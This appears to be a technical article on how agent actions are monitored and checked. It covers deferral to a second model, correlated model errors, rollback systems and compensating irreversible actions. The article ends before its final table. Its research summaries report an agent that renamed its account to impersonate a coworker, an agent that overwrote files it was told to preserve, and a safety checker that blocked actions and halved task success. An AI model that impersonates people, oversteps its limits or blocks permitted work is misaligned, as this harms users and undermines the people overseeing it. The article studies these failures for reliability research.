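### Hard cases and oddities

A good checker flags actions where the agent is likely to have gone wrong. Some of these actions respond to requests that would confuse most models, such as one about an account with six lines, two of them under the same name. The second model will also err more often than usual on such requests, and if it is weaker than the agent, it may well do worse.

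Other flagged actions come from a quirk specific to the agent. For example, if only this agent takes "primary" to mean the customer's own phone, another model will handle those requests as well as it handles any others. Even a weaker model could then do better than the agent on the flagged actions.

In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small agent's alarms mostly pointed to tasks that were also hard for the stronger model. The small agent hands difficult desktop tasks to Claude Opus 5, then watches Opus work and raises an alarm when the small agent's own internal state resembles those from its past failures. Working alone, Opus solved 52% of the 31 tasks that raised an alarm and 75% of the 137 tasks that were handed over without one.

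*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge model called JEV made 75 errors on a benchmark for such models. GPT-6 made only 15 of the same errors, so it could have corrected the other 60.

Many sets of flagged cases include some that a larger model can get right and some that it also gets wrong. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small models that graded educational assessments and passed low-confidence decisions to larger models. It measured agreement with human graders by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The small models' kappa was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the decisions they passed on than on those they kept. The larger models raised kappa on the passed-on decisions by 0.17 to 0.26, closing only part of the gap in all three model families.

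Sometimes no model can decide correctly because the necessary information is missing. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a system passed difficult cases to a further model call. All 25 correctly formatted answers from that call were right when the evidence was intact, but none of 43 were right when compression had removed details from it. This is only one system, but the reason applies generally. If nothing shows which line the customer means, a second model also has to guess.

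### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions with more options, tested on 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

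More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared providers and designs. On the first set, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by over 5 points. Choosing a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

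*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same tendency in newer models. The benchmark tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

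Deferral depends on how often the second model is wrong on the cases that the first gets wrong, whereas these figures describe which wrong answer the models chose. On the legal questions, the weakest model, Command R, made 129 errors and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 29. Even if all of Gemini's errors were on questions that Command R also missed, Gemini would correct 100 of the 129. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 40 errors, so it could have missed every question that Gemini missed. Shared errors therefore limit deferral most when the two models are about equally good, or when the second is weaker.

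The identical wrong answers matter if an operator treats the second model's agreement as confirmation. When Kim and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, the judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. So if the second model proposes the same roaming call as the agent, this is weaker evidence that the call is right than it seems.

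In other experiments with several models, shared errors eliminated most of the expected gain from combining them. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), combining three models to settle bets on real events raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The gain could have been about 9 points if the models' errors had been independent. The models were often wrong on the same questions because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

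*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that the models in a pool were all wrong together on 3.3% of questions, compared with about 0.1% predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models, though according to the paper this simple comparison overstates the gap. Choosing a model for each question gave a gain indistinguishable from zero on that set of questions and made results worse on a harder set.

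It is not clear how best to find a second model that fails on different cases. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same design, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports a small benefit from mixing models. When four copies of Claude Opus read the same transcript, they all misread a teammate in 9.0% of cases. Four different Claude models all did so in 7.5%, even though they were less accurate individually. Mixing removed some errors specific to one model but not those caused by the task's difficulty.

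Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They collected 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs, since two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum, agreement fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors. The relationship is weak, so the method could help an operator draw up a shortlist of models but can't replace a test on flagged actions.

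### Finding errors without being able to fix them

In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible benefit a second model achieves. The task was to decide whether a news article is positive, neutral or negative about a particular person or organisation. An encoder, a small language model trained for the task, labelled 2,155 cases from Slovenian news. The researchers flagged the encoder's 216 least confident labels, of which 90 (42%) were wrong, compared with 20% of all labels.

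They then either replaced the flagged labels with a second encoder's labels or averaged the two encoders' probabilities. They also tried having Gemma 3 27B, a general language model, reconsider the first encoder's label, with the name of the person or organisation either hidden or shown. The table gives the results in Macro-F1, which scores each of the three kinds of label on missed cases and false detections, then averages the three scores.

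| Treatment of the 216 flagged labels | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Wrong afterwards | Change in Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0 | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| Second encoder decides | 24 | 59 | 58% | −3.30 |
| Average of both encoders | 20 | 42 | 52% | −2.52 |
| Gemma reconsiders, name hidden | 8 | 17 | 46% | +0.09 |
| Gemma reconsiders, name shown | 11 | 9 | 41% | +0.90 |
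| Perfect repair | 90 | 0 | 0% | +9.14 |

The best available treatment achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and it may have achieved nothing, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to +2.31. The flags were informative, because wrong labels were twice as common among the flagged cases. But the second encoder was wrong on 58% of those cases, compared with 42% for the first, so handing over the decision led to more errors.

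Gemma did better partly because it read the first encoder's label and usually kept it, so this was closer to revision than to deferral. When Gemma labelled every case without seeing that label, Macro-F1 fell by 10.7 points. A model much worse on the whole task can therefore still be the least harmful choice for a few flagged cases.

The results differed between collections. On English political news, averaging the two encoders gained 1.51 points out of a possible 5.05. So an operator can't assume a second model that helps with billing questions will also help with roaming requests.

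### How cascades set the threshold

Researchers have studied this decision under two names. In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case first and passes some on to a more expensive model. In learning to defer, a classifier learns which cases to leave to an expert, who may be a person. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for a cascade is to hand over a case when

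p₂ − p₁ > k,

where p₁ is the chance that the first model is right on this case, p₂ is the same chance for the second model, and k is the cost of calling the second model, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) had already given the rule for experts, without the cost.

Suppose a flagged roaming call has a 70% chance of being right and the second model would be right 80% of the time. If a wrong setting costs the phone company $20 and using the second model costs $0.50, k is 0.50/20, or 2.5%. The 10-point gain in accuracy is larger than k, so the system should hand over the decision. If the second model would be right only 60% of the time, the system should not hand it over even if using that model were free.

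In practice, nobody knows p₁ and p₂ for a particular case. Many cascades estimate only p₁ and hand over every case where the first model's confidence is below a threshold. This works perfectly if the second model is equally reliable on all cases. For example, if the second model is right 90% of the time on every kind of case and k is 5%, the first model hands over when p₁ is below 85%. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that confidence alone is enough if the cases where the first model is least reliable are also those where the second has the largest advantage.

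That condition fails if the second model is a specialist. A model trained on billing might do badly on roaming requests, even when the agent is very unsure about them. It also fails when some cases have no reliably right answer, because both models do badly on these and the extra call to the second one brings no benefit.

Even a model that is stronger on average sometimes fails where a smaller one succeeds, so *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) proposes predicting what effect a handover would have, rather than how likely the first model is to be wrong. The effect is +1 if the second model corrects an error, −1 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both models are right or both are wrong. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) similarly trains its gate to recognise cases that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right.

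*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) shows mathematically that if two models are equally accurate and a score predicts both models' errors equally well, handing over the cases with the worst scores does no better, averaged over all possible thresholds, than handing over the same number at random. A checker that measures only how difficult a case is could therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be useless for choosing what to hand over.

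### A recent result with computer-use agents

In Wang and colleagues' system, the operator decides what share of tasks the expensive model may take over, and the system sets its threshold at the score that would have handed over that share of past tasks. The score compares the small model's internal state with its states in past successes and failures. The method needs only about 100 past tasks and no further training.

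Wang and colleagues tested this on 262 desktop tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small agent, which solved 37.4% of them on its own. When the system handed 64% of the tasks to Opus 5, it solved 73.7% and cost 19% less than Opus alone, which solved 72.9%. When the same share of tasks was handed over at random, the system solved 61.7%.

Choosing the right tasks accounted for part of the 12-point lead over random choice. The small model's alarms also made Opus discard some of its planned actions and think again with more effort. Without this feature, the system solved 67.9%, about 6 points more than with random choice. The researchers acknowledge that their score estimates the small agent's risk of failure rather than the benefit of handing over the task, so it can waste money on tasks that both models fail.

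### Taking over one action or the rest of the run

Once Opus takes over a task in this system, it keeps control until the end. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) hands over single actions instead. A small model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) proposes each tool call, and a gate decides whether a 7-billion-parameter model should choose the call instead. On 100 office tasks, the small model succeeded in 48% alone and the larger model in 82%. When the larger model chose 30% of the actions, the small model's success rate rose to 69%. It was 60% when the actions to hand over were picked at random, but the difference between the gate and random picking could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

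The benefit disappeared when the small model was almost as good as the larger one. In a separate test of single tool calls, a 3-billion-parameter model was right 88.5% of the time and the larger model 92.3%. When the gate handed over about half of the calls, accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 90.8% for choosing calls at random.

*AgentCollab* (2026) takes a middle course in which a larger model takes over for a limited number of steps and then returns control.

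If the second model takes over halfway through a long task, the result also depends on what it sees of the earlier work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had stronger models take over coding runs from weaker ones. The table shows the share of problems solved and the cost per problem.

| Who did the work | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
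| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 |
| Stronger model took over and read the full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 |
| Stronger model took over and saw only the edited files | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 |

A stronger model that read the full history recovered less than half of the gap between the two models. It did better without the history, which suggests that the weaker model's reasoning misled it, much as a failed attempt can bias a model that revises it. For the Claude models, throwing away the partial work and letting Opus start again would have been cheaper and more accurate.

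By contrast, a weaker model that took over from a stronger one did better when it could read the stronger model's history. This kind of handoff would happen if the operator trusted only an older model. Haiku solved 65.6% of the problems when it could read Opus's history and 60.9% when it saw only the files. Luna solved 81.0% with Sol's history and 75.4% without it.

However, the researchers switched models at preset points rather than when a checker had found something suspicious. A flagged run is more likely to contain a bad idea that the weaker model would follow. A reasonable compromise might be to show the trusted model the tool outputs and leave out the agent's conclusions, but the researchers didn't test this.

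### Asking a person or doing nothing

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) extends the rule from two models to several experts, so the system should pick whichever option is least likely to be wrong on the case in question. If the options also differ in cost, it should pick the one with the smallest expected loss.

Suppose the phone company can ask the customer about each flagged action or leave the settings as they are, and that customers answer wrongly 2% of the time. The table compares these two options with executing the agent's calls and with handing them to a second model that errs on 20% of them.

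| What happens to the 135 flagged actions | Wrong actions | Requests left undone | Customers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute them | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the second model decide | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the customer | about 3 | 0 | 135 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 135 | 0 |

Doing nothing is better than executing the calls if a wrong action is more than 3.4 times as harmful as an undone request (135/40), and better than handing them to the second model if a wrong action is more than 5 times as harmful (135/27). If an interruption is a tenth as bad as an undone request, asking is the best of the four options when a wrong action is between about half and about 45 times as harmful as an undone request.

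A person's reliability can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the system should then use the person's current chance of being right instead of a fixed average. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. At that point, the system might do better to let a second model decide and save the person's attention for more serious cases.

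Thresholds can also depend on what an action could damage. Younesi sorts tool calls into four levels: those that only read data, are easy to reverse, affect other people or money, or are destructive. For example, drafting an email is easy to reverse, but sending it to a customer isn't. The small model needs more confidence to act alone at the higher levels. If neither model's proposal passes the safety rules, the system does nothing or asks the user.

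The small model alone took 8 wrong actions at the two higher levels in 52 test steps, and adding the gate cut this to 2. When Younesi removed the information about risk from the gate, the number rose only to 3, so most of the improvement came from catching errors in general.

Stopping at a flagged action isn't always safe. If the agent has already cancelled a customer's old plan and the checker then flags the call that activates the new one, stopping leaves the customer without service. The default should then be to restore the old plan or bring in a person straight away.

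## Can an agent go back to the point before its mistake?

If a flagged action results from an earlier mistake, replacing the action isn't enough, whichever model writes the replacement. The system may need a rollback, which returns the agent and its environment to an earlier state.

### Why long tasks go wrong

If each step independently has a 1% chance of a mistake and nothing repairs the mistakes, 39% of 50-step tasks contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). At 0.5% per step, the share is 22%. If the agent errs at 1% of steps but the system immediately repairs 80% of those errors, 10% of tasks contain at least one unrepaired mistake.

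Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. If each step is right with probability p, the agent has a 50% chance of getting through ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the task, although real agents correct some of their mistakes. It also assumes that the error rate stays constant, which the paper's experiments contradict.

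Researchers gave models a dictionary with a number for each word. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Their explanation for the further drop is that a model predicts what fits the text so far, and after several wrong totals, another wrong total fits better.

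Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason before answering were mostly unaffected. The difficulty of the steps matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept a simple counter correct over many turns, since adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it.

An agent that reasons can still treat an early misreading as a fact. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because a single language model annotated the runs.

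### How a rollback works

An agent can go back only if the system saved a checkpoint before the mistake. A checkpoint holds the agent's context and the state of its environment at the same moment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's files with git, a version-control tool, after every model call and every tool call.

Suppose the phone company's agent fetches the account record at step 3 and wrongly notes at step 4 that line 2 is the customer's. At step 5 it saves line 2 as her travel phone in the customer database. At step 7 it proposes the roaming call, which the checker flags.

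The system then has to find the step where the mistake began, which is often debatable. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues' annotator traced the failure to an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive, though they were answering slightly different questions.

Next, it chooses a restore point. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recommends the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, because this preserves the most good work. In the example, that is the state just after step 3. A checkpoint from step 6 would keep the wrong note, and one from step 1 would make the agent fetch the record again unnecessarily.

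The system now restores both the context and the environment. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a way to recover agents from crashes during training, requires files, running processes and context to come from the same point in the trajectory. A checkpoint is usable only once the system has captured both the files and the processes. Dokme and colleagues checked that database values, tool outputs and file fingerprints matched the originals before letting a model continue from a restored state.

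Some systems reset the environment to its starting state and repeat the earlier actions instead of saving snapshots. This works well in a simulation. Elsewhere, a repeated command may give a different result, for example if a web page has changed, and repeating a payment would charge the customer twice. AgentRewind avoids these problems by reading the results of earlier steps from its log.

Finally, the system selects what the agent may remember from the abandoned attempt, and the agent continues. The agent should still know that line 2 belongs to the son, but not that line 2 is saved as the travel phone, because the rollback made that false.

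### What happens if the system restores only one part

If the system restores only the context, the database still lists line 2 as the travel phone, but the agent no longer has a record of making that entry. If it restores only the database, the agent still has its wrong note and will probably make the same entry again.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's context to the point before this mistake would not have changed the account's name back.

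Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of each part by switching it off. The table shows the share of 82 engineering tasks that GPT-5.4 solved.

| After a failed attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restore files and context, keep a memory | 87.8% |
| Restore only the context, keep a memory | 43.9% |
| Restore only the files, keep a memory | 65.9% |
| Restore files and context, keep no memory | 51.2% |

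Restoring only the context was much worse than continuing without going back. Rollback without a memory was also worse than continuing, but the test setup probably exaggerates the difference. The model ran at temperature zero, so an agent sent back to the same context would usually make the same choice again. The researchers also ended a run after five submissions in a row had failed for the same reason. A system that resampled at a higher temperature might need the memory less.

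### An assistant that examines every action

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which a generator acts and an assistant reads the trajectory after each action. If the assistant finds a mistake, it identifies the action and explains what was wrong. The system then resets the environment, repeats the actions before the mistake and shows the explanation to the generator. In the main experiments, the same model played both roles.

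Two safeguards reduce false alarms. The system ignores the assistant's feedback if the model gave the words in it an average probability below 93%. In household tasks, it also lets the agent take six actions before the assistant starts checking, because looking in the wrong cupboard is a normal part of searching. Removing the first safeguard lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on household tasks by about 5 points, and removing the second lowered it by 7.5, which is most of what rollback had gained. The system allows at most six rollbacks per task.

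GA-Rollback raised the same model's success rate from 5% to 17% on a number puzzle, from 78% to 90% on household tasks and from 34% to 41% on web shopping. On the puzzle, it used 3.6 times as many tokens as the agent alone and took five times as long. Reflexion, a simpler method that restarts a failed task once with a written lesson, did slightly better on average (50.1% against 48.8%). Combining the two methods raised the average to 53.8%.

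Even an assistant with 0.5 billion parameters raised success on household tasks from 78% to 83%. A model that small is bad at detecting mistakes, so part of the improvement may come simply from trying again.

When Yu and colleagues ran GA-Rollback with DeepSeek-V3, it did worse than an ordinary agent on all three of their benchmarks. Simple rollback had similarly failed to help several agents in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. On household tasks, GA-Rollback succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the ordinary agent. Rollbacks can't explain the whole 23-point loss, because there were only about 22 of them per 100 tasks. Some other difference in how the two agents were set up must have contributed. Yu and colleagues were also testing a competing method, so this result is only moderate evidence against GA-Rollback.

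### An agent that decides for itself

AgentRewind lets the agent decide whether to go back and gives it two extra tools. One lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other returns the agent to a checkpoint it chooses and adds a note from the abandoned attempt to the restored context, which also keeps the notes from all previous abandoned attempts.

Zhuang and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, MettleBench, in which each task has 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement the agent has not met. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with each of four strategies, averaged over three runs.

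| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue after a failed submission | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Continue, with a small model approving each action | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the lead over restarting could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In the second row, a checker again made a good agent worse. The small model blocked actions it judged unsafe, and GPT-5.4 solved just over half as many tasks as without the checker.

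One task shows why going back part of the way can be better than starting again. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and build a catalogue that included six deliberately broken files, which had to stay unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals. Restarting brought back the originals but discarded the repairs, and none of the 26 restarts produced a complete solution. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it built the catalogue, kept its repairs, used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

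Across all 246 GPT-5.4 runs, using AgentRewind instead of continuing turned 69 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. It recovered about 74% of failures and lost about 4% of successes. If both rates stayed the same, AgentRewind would help, by the test for whole runs described earlier, as long as the agent failed on more than about 5% of tasks.

These rates are favourable partly because the tests are reliable. A run ends as soon as the work passes them, so a false alarm can't make the agent roll back a finished solution. The tasks also include many operations that the agent's ordinary tools can't undo, such as deleting a database column, so rollback has more to repair. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks by other researchers, AgentRewind solved 83.1%, continuing solved 78.7% (four fewer tasks), and restarting solved 70.8%.

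The benefit of going back was clearest when the agent was already stuck. Starting from identical copies of 50 failed states, agents that could go back completed 15 tasks, while agents that could only continue completed 4.

### A reviewer who can refuse

In Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), the method tested by Yu and colleagues, the agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer is the same model with a different prompt. It also inspects the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if its last inspection found cause for concern. These inspections can catch an agent that is repeating itself without noticing.

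If the reviewer approves, the model first narrows the search to a short stretch of the trajectory and then picks a checkpoint within it. Before the checkpoint is restored, the model writes down facts learned about the environment, results from earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. The agent reads these notes after going back.

The researchers tested the parts separately on 271 simulated science experiments. The table shows the percentage completed.

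| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.4 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Lesson without rollback | 34.0 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Rollback without a lesson for the agent | 35.4 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Both | 36.7 | 76.8 | 79.7 |

Both parts helped every model, and combining them worked best, but the choice of restore point mattered a great deal. With Qwen3.8-27B, always returning to the start gave 71.6%, and picking a checkpoint without first narrowing the search gave 72.0%. Giving the agent a lesson without restoring the environment gave 75.6%, so rolling back to a badly chosen point can be worse than not rolling back.

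What triggered a review mattered less. With DeepSeek-V3, the success rate was 76.8% when reviews could be triggered by either the agent or a schedule, 73.4% when only the agent could trigger them, and 72% to 75% when they happened only on a schedule.

### How the three systems compare

| | GA-Rollback | AgentRewind | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the rollback | An assistant that checks each action | The agent | A reviewer, at the agent's request or on a schedule |
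| What the agent keeps | The assistant's explanation and past mistakes | Its own notes from every abandoned attempt | Facts, past results and the reason for the latest failure |
| Cost | 3.6 times the tokens on number puzzles | No separate reviewer, but no limit on steps or tokens | About 10 extra model calls per science task with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Gain in success rate | 7 to 12 points with Qwen2.5-14B | 26 points on MettleBench and 4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with GPT-5.4 | 5 to 8 points, averaged over three benchmarks |

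The gains come from different models and tasks, so we can't use them to rank the systems. An operator with good tests could reasonably start with AgentRewind's design, because the agent learns from the tests that its work has failed and no second model has to guess. If there are no such tests, RIR's reviewer seems a better choice than GA-Rollback's assistant, which judges every action. RIR averaged about one rollback per science task, compared with about three for GA-Rollback, so it discarded less of the agent's work.

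### When the lesson is wrong

Returning an agent to an earlier point without a lesson from its mistake often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. But a written lesson can also make the agent repeat its old approach, much as a model that sees a failed program can stay too close to it when rewriting it.

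Yu and colleagues describe two such failures, from runs in which they allowed extra steps so that the agent could roll back repeatedly. In the first, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only free hand, so every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed these failures to the objects, and its memory accumulated several entries saying that the cloth, which was the right object, could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to a point before it took the towel, but it immediately took the towel again.

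In the second, the agent had a recipe for making red paper by mixing paper and red paint. When its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, the lesson was to find the correct name or method. The agent then tried 39 variations on handling the paper but never tried to mix anything, although it read the recipe 13 times.

A rollback can also work when the reviewer draws the wrong lesson from the mistake. In another run, an agent tried to pick up a battery that was in a different room, and the reviewer blamed the wording of the command. The rollback happened to return the agent to the room with the battery, where the same command succeeded.

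These cases suggest that an agent should keep its observations and be careful with its explanations. RIR's instructions partly require this. A lesson has to name the conditions under which an action failed, because an agent that reads "X does not work" will avoid X everywhere. Only actions that the agent carried out count as evidence, and the memory must not describe the present state, which the rollback has changed. In the roaming task, "the account record lists line 2 under the son's number" follows these rules, while "roaming cannot be enabled on this account" would stop the agent from trying the right line. The cloth case shows that a model can break such rules even when they are in its prompt.

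Repeated rollbacks to the same checkpoint are a warning sign that the harness can detect without another model call. In the cloth task, six of nine rollbacks returned to the same checkpoint, and in the red paper task, seven of fourteen did. If an agent keeps failing from the same point, the system could delete the explanations from the agent's memory and keep only the observations, or hand the decision to another model. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues tested this, but it would be easy to try.

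## What can be repaired once an action has taken effect?

A rollback restores only what the system controls, such as files, a database or the agent's context. If the agent has emailed a customer or paid a supplier, restoring yesterday's database doesn't recall the email or return the money. What can be repaired depends on the kind of action and on whether anyone notices the mistake and knows how to undo it.

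### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the outside world.

| Class | Can the system undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file, switching a setting on |
| Compensable | No, but another action can make up for it | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
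| Irreversible | No | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

(They call the first class "idempotent", a word programmers normally use for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice.)

The class of an action can change with the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Enabling roaming on the son's line can be reversed exactly until his phone uses data abroad, and after that the company can only refund the charges. If an agent overwrites a customer's address and nobody recorded the old one, the system can't restore it, so the harness should save the old value before every write.

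Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. This is reasonable for a wrong meeting time, but if the agent has sent one customer's bill to another, a second email can't undo the disclosure. A cautious operator should treat messages with private information as irreversible.

Their central claim is that the reversibility of an agent's actions bounds the agent's flexibility. A better planner can't unsend an email or recall a settled payment. They acknowledge in their proof that this follows directly from the definitions, but it leads to the useful advice to change the tools. Developers can add a cancellation function to a booking tool, make actions reversible by default, and move irreversible steps to the end of a task.

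They also suggest rating a task by the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible, and claim that this share sets a minimum for how many irreversible actions to expect. That doesn't follow, because an agent may have ten irreversible tools and never call them. An operator should instead count the calls to such tools in past runs.

### How databases compensate

A bank transfer takes money out of one account and puts it into another. A database runs both changes as one transaction, so if the second change fails, the database cancels the first, and other programs never see the money missing. To do this, the database often has to block other programs from using the affected records until the transaction ends. That is fine for a fraction of a second but impractical for work that takes hours or involves several companies.

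In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction has a compensating transaction that makes up for its effects. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

For example, suppose the phone company moves a customer to a new plan by charging a $10 fee, ordering a SIM card and activating the plan. If the activation fails, the system cancels the SIM card order and then refunds the fee. The customer's statement now shows a charge and a refund, so the system has not quite returned to its state before the saga. Compensation can also fail. If the SIM card has already shipped, it is too late to cancel the order and someone has to arrange a return.

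*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. A compensating step written by a language model may itself be wrong, so it is safer for developers to write and test the step in advance if they can.

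Zhai and colleagues tested compensation in cases where users change their minds, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has started arranging an indoor dinner. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from that point and continues. They compared it with other methods, running each 144 times with DeepSeek-V3, and a language-model judge rated the results from 1 to 5.

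| After the user's change of mind | Rating | Completed steps discarded | Undo actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo from the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the first two ratings could be due to chance. Undoing from the first conflict used about 17% more tokens than restarting, but it took fewer undo actions, which matters when each one means a cancellation fee or an apology to a supplier.

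The tools in this experiment were simulated. The task was also easier than repairing a mistake, because the user told the agent what had changed, whereas nobody tells an agent that it has enabled roaming on the wrong line.

### Picking up after another agent's mistake

Dokme and colleagues built SecondChance to study what agents do after such a mistake. To collect mistakes, they had ten open models attempt tasks in three simulated settings. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank, and a language model plays the customer. BFCL gives the agent a fixed series of requests that require tool calls. In AppWorld, the agent works with a person's everyday apps, including one for payments.

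A program compared every change the agents made with a reference solution and flagged 1,886 possible errors in 4,568 attempts. The researchers selected 129 of them: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. They then restored the state immediately after each error and had other models continue from there, with one of four levels of help:

- **None:** the model continues from the ordinary history.
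- **Notice:** a sentence adds that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **Location:** the sentence also names the wrong action.
- **Repair plan:** the model also learns what the action changed, a tested way to undo it if there is one, and when to involve the user.

Ten open models were tested on all 129 errors, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, on only the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. With one continuation per model and error at each of four levels of help, the total is 5,760.

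Some errors can't be repaired, and it would be unfair to blame a model for leaving them, so the researchers labelled each error before testing any model. They called a fix "demonstrated" if they had corrected the error themselves using permitted actions, "proven impossible" if they could establish from the environment's code that no available operation would correct it, and "unknown" otherwise. A fix was demonstrated for 57 errors, proven impossible for 15 and unknown for 57.

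A "complete recovery" requires the agent to correct the error and finish the original task without damaging anything else. If there is a customer, the agent must also follow company policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the mistake, before or after correcting it.

### Why an alarm is not enough

The table gives the number of errors corrected and of complete recoveries at each level of help.

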